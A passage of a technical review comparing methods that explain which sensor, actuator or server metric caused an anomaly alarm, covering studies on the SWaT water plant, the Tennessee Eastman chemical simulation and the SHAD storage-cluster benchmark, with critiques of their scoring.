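The convolutional network was the best at locating manipulations, but it ranked the right component first in only 39% of the cases it detected. The linear model detected more manipulations than any of the networks but was much worse at locating them. Fung and colleagues say this is because it predicts each component only from that component's own past, so it cannot represent how a change in one component leads to a change in another.

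The comparison is not quite fair. The linear model had a looser threshold, which one in 200 normal time steps would exceed, and each detector was scored only on the manipulations it detected. The GRU missed 70 of the 156 manipulations, so it may have been scored on easier cases.

The study also reports results for all 156 manipulations with the input window starting at the same moment for every detector, which makes the comparison fairer. Weighted by the number of cases, the AvgRank is about .22 for the convolutional network, .23 for the LSTM, .24 for the GRU and .29 for the linear model. Most of the gap between the linear model and the GRU disappears, and the GRU no longer has the best AvgRank. The original gap therefore came mostly from differences in which manipulations each detector had caught and when.

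At the moment of the alarm, the attribution methods did worse than sorting by error on all three networks. On the convolutional network, SHAP had an AvgRank of .224, LEMNA .246 and the saliency map .257. This was unexpected because Fung and colleagues had chosen these three methods for their good results in a preliminary test. In that test, they took a normal window, shifted one component by two standard deviations and used the network's original prediction as the correct answer, so that the shift was the only source of error. On SWaT, the saliency map and SHAP ranked the shifted component between second and third on average, while sorting by error ranked it about 16th.

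### Too early and too late

In the preliminary test, the input window always included the altered readings. In a real attack, whether it includes them depends on when the alarm comes. Fung and colleagues illustrate this with SWaT attack 10, in which the attackers raised the reading of AIT504, a sensor that measures salt in the purified water. The false reading caused the reverse osmosis stage to start shutting down. The GRU's prediction error for AIT504 was too small to trigger an alarm, and the GRU raised one only after more than 100 seconds, when other components had begun to react.

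The 50-step input window could be in three places:

- If it ends when the attack begins, it contains only normal readings, so no score over the inputs can reveal the manipulation.
- If it ends at the alarm, many components have already drifted from their expected values, and the original cause is hard to pick out.
- If it begins with the attack, it contains the false readings and relatively little of their later effects.

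The next table divides the convolutional network's detections by how long the alarm took and gives the AvgRank of each method at the alarm.

| Time steps until the alarm | Cases | Sorting by error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 52 | .253 | .304 | .279 | .388 |
| 50–99 | 10 | .228 | .145 | .113 | .122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | .095 | .225 | .182 | .096 |

Early alarms clearly harm the attributions, especially LEMNA's. The evidence that late alarms harm them is weaker. The saliency map and SHAP get worse after 100 steps, as the example suggests, but LEMNA and sorting by error do best then. The rows also contain different manipulations, and the middle row has only ten.

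Sorting by error also does badly on early alarms, which is odd because an abrupt false reading should immediately produce a large error in the manipulated component, before anything else reacts. One possible reason is that some of these alarms were already on before the attack began and had nothing to do with it.

When Fung and colleagues started every window at the beginning of the manipulation, LEMNA's AvgRank improved from .246 to .112 on the convolutional network, from .242 to .083 on the GRU and from .236 to .107 on the LSTM, making it the best method on all three. The AvgRank of sorting by error barely changed. LEMNA can therefore do well when the windows start at the right time, but finding that time required the attack log, which an operator would not have.

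LEMNA also worked on manipulations that the detector had missed. On the convolutional network, its AvgRank was .112 for detected cases and .106 for missed ones, while sorting by error went from .164 to .334. On the GRU, LEMNA did somewhat worse on missed cases (.136, against .083). An attribution can therefore reveal a detector's response to a manipulated component even if the total error stays below the threshold. Without an alarm, though, nobody would know when to look. Fung and colleagues suggest using attributions after an incident, when engineers can go through stored data and try several start times.

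The study lacks a simple control, which is to rank the components by how many standard deviations their readings lie from the normal mean. If readings are roughly normally distributed, about 5% of them are at least two standard deviations away. In the chemical simulation, even the component with the smallest manipulation would then rank about third or fourth of 53 without any detector, before the rest of the plant reacted. This control would fail on the subtlest SWaT manipulations, one of which is only 0.06 standard deviations. But without it, one cannot tell how much of LEMNA's success depends on what the detector has learned and how much on the manipulated readings being extreme.

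### Valves, pumps and a combined ranking

The type of component made a large difference. These are the AvgRanks on the convolutional network for all 156 manipulations, with the window starting at the manipulation:

| Method | Sensors | Actuators with continuous settings | Actuators with fixed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by error | .162 | .306 | .330 |
| Saliency map | .176 | .059 | .281 |
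| SHAP | .176 | .059 | .275 |
| LEMNA | .085 | .034 | .291 |

Sorting by error works best for sensors. The attribution methods are excellent for actuators with continuous settings but poor for those with fixed states, such as a valve that is either open or closed. Fung and colleagues suggest that the methods do poorly on these because they treat the valve's state as a number that could take any value between open and closed.

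The difference may also come partly from the plants. Actuators with continuous settings come mainly from the chemical simulation, where each run changes one component by at least two standard deviations. Those with fixed states come from the water plants, where attacks overlap with the effects of other attacks and some manipulations are tiny. Every method located larger manipulations more easily.

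Because the methods have different strengths, Fung and colleagues combine three of them. With $e_j$, $g_j$ and $l_j$ for the normalised scores from sorting by error, the saliency map and LEMNA,

$$s_j = e_j + w_j\,(g_j + l_j), \qquad w_j = 1 \text{ for sensors}, \quad w_j = \beta \text{ for actuators}$$

The combined ranking was better than each of its parts at most time steps, including when the window ended at the alarm. The best values of $\beta$ were between 1.5 and 3.25, and the ranking did best with $\beta$ = 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Waiting brings more manipulated readings into the window without requiring anyone to know when the attack began.

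The researchers chose $\beta$ using the same manipulations on which they report the results, so it may look better than it would on a new plant. Besides favouring the better method for actuators, a $\beta$ above 1 moves all actuators up the list relative to sensors if the scores are positive. This helps when the attack is on a pump but not when it is on a level sensor.

### What seven operators wanted

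To find out whether an imperfect list would still be useful, Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who run or secure industrial systems. The participants saw a sample list for a SWaT attack and rated the usefulness of versions of different lengths, from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). They rated each length at three error rates, where an error means the list leaves out the manipulated component. The table gives each error rate with its average rating.

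| Components shown | High error | Medium error | Low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70%: 1.29 | 40%: 2.00 | 20%: 2.86 |
| 5 | 50%: 1.57 | 30%: 2.57 | 10%: 4.14 |
| 10 | 40%: 1.57 | 20%: 2.86 | 5%: 4.29 |
| 20 | 30%: 2.14 | 10%: 3.14 | 5%: 4.43 |

Although a list of all 34 components in the version of SWaT used for the survey can't leave anything out, it received a rating of only 2.43. Fung and colleagues estimate that the medium error rates roughly match those of their combined ranking, and the high rates match those of sorting by error. On that basis, operators would find a list of 20 components from the combined ranking moderately useful. Participants said they would use the list to decide which tests to run next. Some complained that existing detectors send them on "wild goose chases" or give too little context.

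The ratings may also reflect how the survey presented the options. A 10% error rate was rated 4.14 with five components and 3.14 with 20. Operators may prefer the shorter list, but 10% was the lowest of the three error rates offered for five components and the middle one for 20. The survey had seven participants and used hypothetical lists, so it is better evidence that errors matter to operators than of how many components to show.

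### Replacing a sensor's history with a plausible one

In 2026, Mishra, Patil and colleagues, in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, addressed the problem of unrealistic replacement values, such as a tank level that contradicts the current flow. Their method looks for normal windows in which the other components behaved much as they do now, and takes the replacement from those. With $f(W)$ for the anomaly score of the current window, $K$ for the number of similar windows, and $W^{(-j)}$ for the window without component $j$,

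$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[f(W) - f\big(W^{(-j)},\, W'_{k,j}\big)\Big]$$

Here $W'_{k,j}$ is the history of component $j$ in the $k$-th similar window. The score is therefore the average fall in the anomaly score when component $j$ behaves as it normally would under the current conditions. The researchers use three similar windows, which they find by comparing compressed versions of the data. They compress the data with either a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns a short summary of each window, or UMAP, which keeps similar windows close together.

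Their main measure on SWaT is top-3 recall, the share of an attack's manipulated components that appear among the three highest-scored, averaged over attacks. The detector is also a VAE, with an F1 score of .926.

| Method | Top-3 recall | Top-10 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional attribution, VAE | .537 | .694 |
| Conditional attribution, UMAP | .481 | .638 |
| ShaTS, a SHAP method for time series | .393 | .601 |
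| AERCA, which looks for causal links | .290 | .455 |
| Kernel SHAP | .055 | .138 |

Picking three of the 51 components at random would give a recall of about .059, so Kernel SHAP performs at chance here, as it did on the bird outlines. Conditional attribution does far better and is clearly ahead of ShaTS. There is weaker evidence that the choice of similar windows explains this lead, because the researchers compare similar and randomly chosen normal windows only through example heat maps, though these do look cleaner with similar windows. Late alarms could also be a problem for this method. Once an attack has spread, the other components are abnormal too, and there may be no normal window that closely resembles them.

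With the VAE version, top-3 recall also fell as the window got longer, from .592 for five time steps to .537 for the 50 used in the main results and .287 for 500. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a window should contain the manipulation but not much else.

Mishra and colleagues also list the result for each of 36 attacks. Their attack numbers differ from those in the 2024 study and run to 41 with five missing, which probably explains the two counts of SWaT's attacks. The VAE version ranked all the manipulated components in the top three for 17 attacks, only some of them for five attacks, and none for 14. Attacks 19 and 20 both involve the sensor AIT504, but it received 92.5% of the total attribution in attack 20 and did not reach the top five in attack 19.

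Attack 30 shows that a method can rank an attack's consequences above the false reading. Kravchik and Shabtai describe this attack as an attempt to empty the first tank. The attackers fixed the reading of its level sensor, LIT101, at 700 millimetres and kept the outflow pump P101 running for 20 minutes. Conditional attribution placed none of the three manipulated components in its top three. The pump, which would still have led an operator to the right tank, appeared in the top five along with a valve, while LIT101 appeared only in the top ten.

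In attack 36, the overall ranking missed the manipulated component, but a separate measure that tracks the ranking over time was fairly high, at .716. This measure combines how early a correct component first enters the top three with how long it stays there. If both parts have equal weight, a correct component was in the top three for at least 56% of the attack. A list that updated during the attack would have helped an operator more than a single overall ranking.

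High detection accuracy again did not guarantee good localisation. The most accurate of the five detectors tested had an F1 score of .975, but the best top-3 recall on it was .569.

### Scoring the plant instead of the detector

*From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) scores components without using a detector's decision. It models the plant as a network of connected components and assigns each combination of readings an energy, which is low for normal combinations and high for unusual ones. A component's basic score is the size of the energy's derivative with respect to the component's reading or, for a pump, the difference in energy between on and off. Further scores measure the component's effect on the whole plant and its interactions with neighbouring components. Because these scores don't explain a detector, they can be plausible but not faithful to one.

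The researchers tested the method on subsets of SWaT's components. As the subsets grew, the component ranked first went from usually wrong to almost always right, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell. Both can happen if an attack affects several components, because the method may rank one of them first and the others far down. The researchers compared the method only with GNNExplainer, which explains graph neural networks and almost never ranked a correct component first. They did not compare it with SHAP or with sorting components by error, so it is hard to say how much the new method improves on the others tested on SWaT.

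The energy model also does not distinguish cause from effect. In an example from Evangelatos and colleagues, a false low reading keeps an inflow pump running until the tank overflows. The model can show that the reading and the pump do not fit together, but the researchers rely on knowledge of the control system to decide which is the cause.

### Judging chemical faults by process knowledge

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, also use the Tennessee Eastman process, but with a classifier instead of an anomaly detector. Their LSTM assigns each recording to one of the simulator's standard faults. They apply integrated gradients and SHAP, average the attributions over the first 100 samples after each fault begins, and judge whether the highest-scored variables make sense for that fault. They do not calculate a localisation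 score.

When the inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water changes, both methods rank the same three variables highest: the reactor temperature, the cooling water's outlet temperature, and the valve that controls the water's flow. No sensor measures the inlet temperature, so neither method could have marked the fault itself. The valve is working properly and moves because the controller is compensating for the change. An explanation that marks a healthy component can therefore still lead an engineer to the right part of the plant.

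The methods disagree about a fault that randomly varies the composition of one feed. Integrated gradients again mark the cooling water temperature and valve, while SHAP marks the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water. Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP is more informative here because the variables it marks depart further from normal operation. Sorting by error uses the same reasoning, and it often led to the wrong component in the manipulated plants. How far a variable departs from normal also doesn't show whether the classifier relies on it.

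The simulator measures the three substances involved in the fault in the reactor feed, downstream of where the fault occurs. Both methods give these measurements unremarkable scores, although the classifier recognises the fault with 99% accuracy. The classifier may identify the fault from the plant's response, without using the composition.

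## A storage cluster with injected failures

Computer clusters pose much the same problem as the water plants, because a failure in one component soon affects others. A cluster can report hundreds or thousands of metrics, such as the processor load of each server and the read rate of each disk, and an engineer responding to an alarm needs to know which to check. In two benchmarks, researchers caused failures in real clusters at known times. The first, from 2020, labels only the time of each failure, while the second, from 2026, also labels the metrics of the failed component.

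### Labels for the time of a failure

For *Exathlon*, Jacob, Song and colleagues (2020) recorded ten programs running on Apache Spark, a system that spreads data processing over several computers. Each of their 93 recordings has 2,283 metrics, logged once a second. They caused 97 anomalies across 34 of the recordings, for instance by flooding a program with input, cutting off its input or killing one of its processes.

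Each anomaly has two labelled intervals. The root cause interval covers the disturbance, and the extended effect interval then runs until the important metrics return to normal or the program crashes. For example, a killed worker process restarts after ten seconds, but the delays it causes can last much longer. The researchers set the end of the extended effect interval by hand.

The labels don't list the affected metrics, so Jacob and colleagues could not compare explanations with a mask. Instead, they counted the metrics in each explanation and checked whether explanations of similar anomalies used the same ones. If the explanation was a rule, such as "this metric is below a certain value", they also tested how accurately the rule detected other anomalous data.

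They applied LIME to an anomaly detector, along with two methods, EXstream and MacroBase, that compare anomalous data directly with normal data. For one anomaly with stalled input, they explained five different samples of the data. EXstream returned the same single metric each time, while LIME returned five different sets of metrics, with no metric common to all five. MacroBase's rules detected the rest of the same anomaly with an average precision of .76 and recall of .75, but other anomalies of the same type with only .58 and .59.

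An explanation method can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it always highlights the same irrelevant metric. Two explanations can also highlight different metrics and both be right, because the numbers of received and processed records both fall when input stalls.

### Four metrics for a disk, 47 for a server

*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) presents SHAD, a benchmark with labels for individual metrics. It contains 215 recordings from a test cluster that runs Scality's commercial storage software. Each recording lasts 18 hours and has 171 metrics, logged once a minute. The cluster has three storage servers, each with seven disks and six storage nodes, programs that each manage a share of the stored objects. It receives a steady stream of requests throughout each recording, mostly to read objects.

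In 83 recordings nothing fails. Each of the others contains one kind of failure:

- In 38 recordings, the researchers detached one to four data disks, either together or at different times.
- In 48, they cut a server off from the network or gradually slowed its connection.
- In 46, they killed one to three storage nodes on one or more servers.

According to Stanzione and colleagues, the labels mark only the metrics of the components they targeted. The published averages almost exactly match a count of four labelled metrics for a failed disk and 47 for a failed server. The disk's four are its read rate, write rate, activity and used space. The server's 47 are 19 of its own plus four for each of its seven disks.

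This rule also explains the high counts for storage nodes. No metric belongs to a single node, so killing one of a server's six nodes labels all 47 of the server's metrics, including those of its operating system disk. For simultaneous node failures, the detailed results give an average of 100.7 anomalous metrics. The average in the study's text is 140, which is close to the 141 metrics of three servers, but only three of the 14 recordings involve all three.

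A label therefore means that a metric belongs to the targeted disk or server, whether or not it changed. Some metrics also change without being labeled. When a server drops off the network, about a third of client requests fail and the cluster's throughput falls visibly, but by the same arithmetic, the 30 metrics that describe the whole cluster are never labeled.

*Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection for Software Systems via Attentive Multi-modal Learning* (2022) labels spreading failures differently. Its annotators check whether the data show the expected effect of an injected fault, rather than treating the fault's whole period as abnormal, because many systems absorb faults without any visible effect. SHAD's labels cover the failure even though its storage software is also built to absorb failures and losing one disk or node often has little effect on it.

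*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) takes a benchmark that labels the software service where each fault began, and adds the route by which the fault reached the service that raised the alarm. The researchers reconstruct this route as a graph, with an arrow for each step from one service to the next, and support each step with abnormal requests, metrics or logs. Such a graph can be used to distinguish an explanation that marks a real consequence of the fault from one that marks something unrelated, whereas SHAD's labels treat both as equally wrong.

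### A ranking score with a moving chance level

Stanzione and colleagues score each ranking of the metrics with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from web search. A labelled metric in position $r$ earns a credit of $1/\log_2(1+r)$, which is 1 for first place, .63 for second and .50 for third. NDCG divides the total credit by that of a perfect ranking. With $L$ labelled metrics, a list that stops at position $k$, and $y_r$ = 1 if the metric in position $r$ has a label and 0 if not,

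$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k} y_r / \log_2(1+r)}{\sum_{r=1}^{\min(k,L)} 1/\log_2(1+r)}$$

Suppose there are five metrics, and the two that belong to a failed disk rank second and fourth. The DCG over the full list is .63 + .43 = 1.06, and a perfect ranking would have a DCG of 1 + .63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is .65. This is below the average for random rankings, which is .72. If four of the five metrics belonged to the failed disk, random rankings would average .92.

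Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, proved that the NDCG of a full list approaches 1 for every ranking as the list grows. They also proved that NDCG can still reliably distinguish a better ranking from a worse one. The score is therefore useful for comparing rankings but means little on its own.

Stopping the list early lowers the chance level. If $k$ is no larger than $L$, each position in a random ranking holds a labelled metric with probability $L/N$, where $N$ is the number of metrics, so the average NDCG is exactly $L/N$. For SHAD's 171 metrics, the chance levels would be as follows:

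| Failure | Labelled metrics | Chance level, full list | Chance level, list stops at $L$ or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | .28 | .02 |
| One server | 47 | .69 | .27 |
| Nodes on all three servers | 141 | .95 | .82 |

The study's own random rankings scored .02 for single disks and .26 for single servers, which fits the shorter list.

### Eighteen detectors and three rankings

The researchers first tested how well 18 detectors find the time of a failure. Ten of them learned from the 83 normal recordings, and eight needed no such training. The score was a form of the area under the precision-recall curve that tolerates alarms up to 25 minutes outside the labelled period. That margin is generous for single-server failures, since all the planned ones lasted 25 minutes or less.

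Five detectors performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them. OmniAnomaly, USAD and an autoencoder compress the signal, rebuild it and measure the error. The fourth, a convolutional network, predicts the next reading. The fifth, KMeansAD, sorts stretches of signal into clusters and measures how far each stretch lies from the centre of its cluster. KMeansAD was the only one of the five not trained on the normal recordings.

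No detector did well on every type of failure. The trained detectors were better at detecting faint failures, such as the loss of one disk or node, while KMeansAD was better when a server failure changed most metrics at once. Stanzione and colleagues suggest that neural networks may perform poorly on readings so unlike their training data.

The localisation test used OmniAnomaly, the convolutional network and KMeansAD, and ranked the metrics by how much each one contributed to a given detector's anomaly score. The table gives the NDCG.

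| Failure | Labelled metrics, average | Convolutional network | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single disk | 4 | .00 | .00 | .00 | .02 |
| Disks at different times | 11.3 | .02 | .07 | .00 | .05 |
| Simultaneous disks | 12 | .05 | .11 | .00 | .08 |
| Single server | 47 | .27 | .16 | .17 | .26 |
| Slowed server | 47 | .27 | .25 | .24 | .26 |
| Servers at different times | 94 | .27 | .23 | .18 | .27 |
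| Nodes on one server | 47 | .24 | .18 | .29 | .26 |
| Nodes at different times | 114.6 | .38 | .35 | .42 | .40 |
| Simultaneous nodes | 100.7 | .57 | .46 | .60 | .57 |

The scores rise from .00 for single disks to about .5 or .6 for simultaneous nodes, but the random scores rise with them. For servers that fail at different times, the random score is only .27 despite an average of 94 labelled metrics. These failures never overlap, so only 47 metrics are labelled at any moment.

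Stanzione and colleagues call the detectors nearly indistinguishable from a random ranking. That is accurate for the convolutional network, which stays within .03 of random on every type of failure. The other two sometimes do clearly worse than random, for example when a single server fails. Their highest-ranked metrics then tend to come from outside the failed server, perhaps because the failure also disrupts the other servers and the cluster as a whole.

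OmniAnomaly does slightly better than random only on the three types of node failure, and a software bug may have helped it. In 16 of the 46 node recordings, killing a node also made the server's monitoring program discard other metrics from that server. The researchers fixed the bug and repeated those runs but kept both versions in the benchmark. Scoring the two versions separately would show whether OmniAnomaly's small lead comes from the missing data.

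The researchers also gave five language models statistics, plots or descriptions of each recording and asked them to name at least one affected metric. Even the most accurate model, Grok, was right less than 5% of the time. Telling the models whether a recording contained an anomaly raised their accuracy by about seven percentage points on average.

Detectors' own scores have worked better on SMD, an older collection of server recordings. Each recording has 38 metrics, and the labels mark those that contribute to each anomaly. *Moon* (2025) takes as many of the highest-scoring metrics as there are labelled ones and measures how many of the labelled metrics are among them. Its detector found 53%, and an earlier one, TranAD, found 49%. Both results are above chance unless the labels typically cover about half of the metrics. Labels for metrics that contribute to an anomaly may be easier to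 match than labels for every metric on a failed server.

### Errors and attributions

For OmniAnomaly and the convolutional network, the localisation test sorted the metrics by error. On the water and chemical plants, the attribution method LEMNA had a better AvgRank than sorting by error when the input window began with the attack, but Stanzione and colleagues did not test any attribution method on SHAD. They call their approach traditional and leave more refined methods to future work.

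Their result shows that a detector can be among the best at detecting failures even though its largest errors seldom fall on the failed component. It doesn't show that SHAP or integrated gradients would be equally bad at locating the failed component when applied to the same detectors.

Even sorting by error might do better if each metric's error were divided by its usual error in the normal recordings. Some metrics are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, and they could top the list in every recording. That would explain why OmniAnomaly scores .00 on all three types of disk failure, and the correction would test this explanation.

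However, a better attribution method might not raise the score. Suppose a disk fails and a detector raises the alarm because the servers have started rebuilding the copies of data lost with the disk. A faithful attribution would mark the metrics that count rebuilding tasks. These metrics belong to the servers, so they are not labelled for a disk failure, and the NDCG could still be zero. The engineer would learn that the cluster was rebuilding data, but not which disk to replace.

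Stanzione and colleagues suggest studying how well detectors work without the directly affected metrics. A related test would replace the failed disk's four metrics with readings from a normal recording and rerun the same detector. A low NDCG would count against an attribution method only if this replacement sharply lowered the anomaly score.
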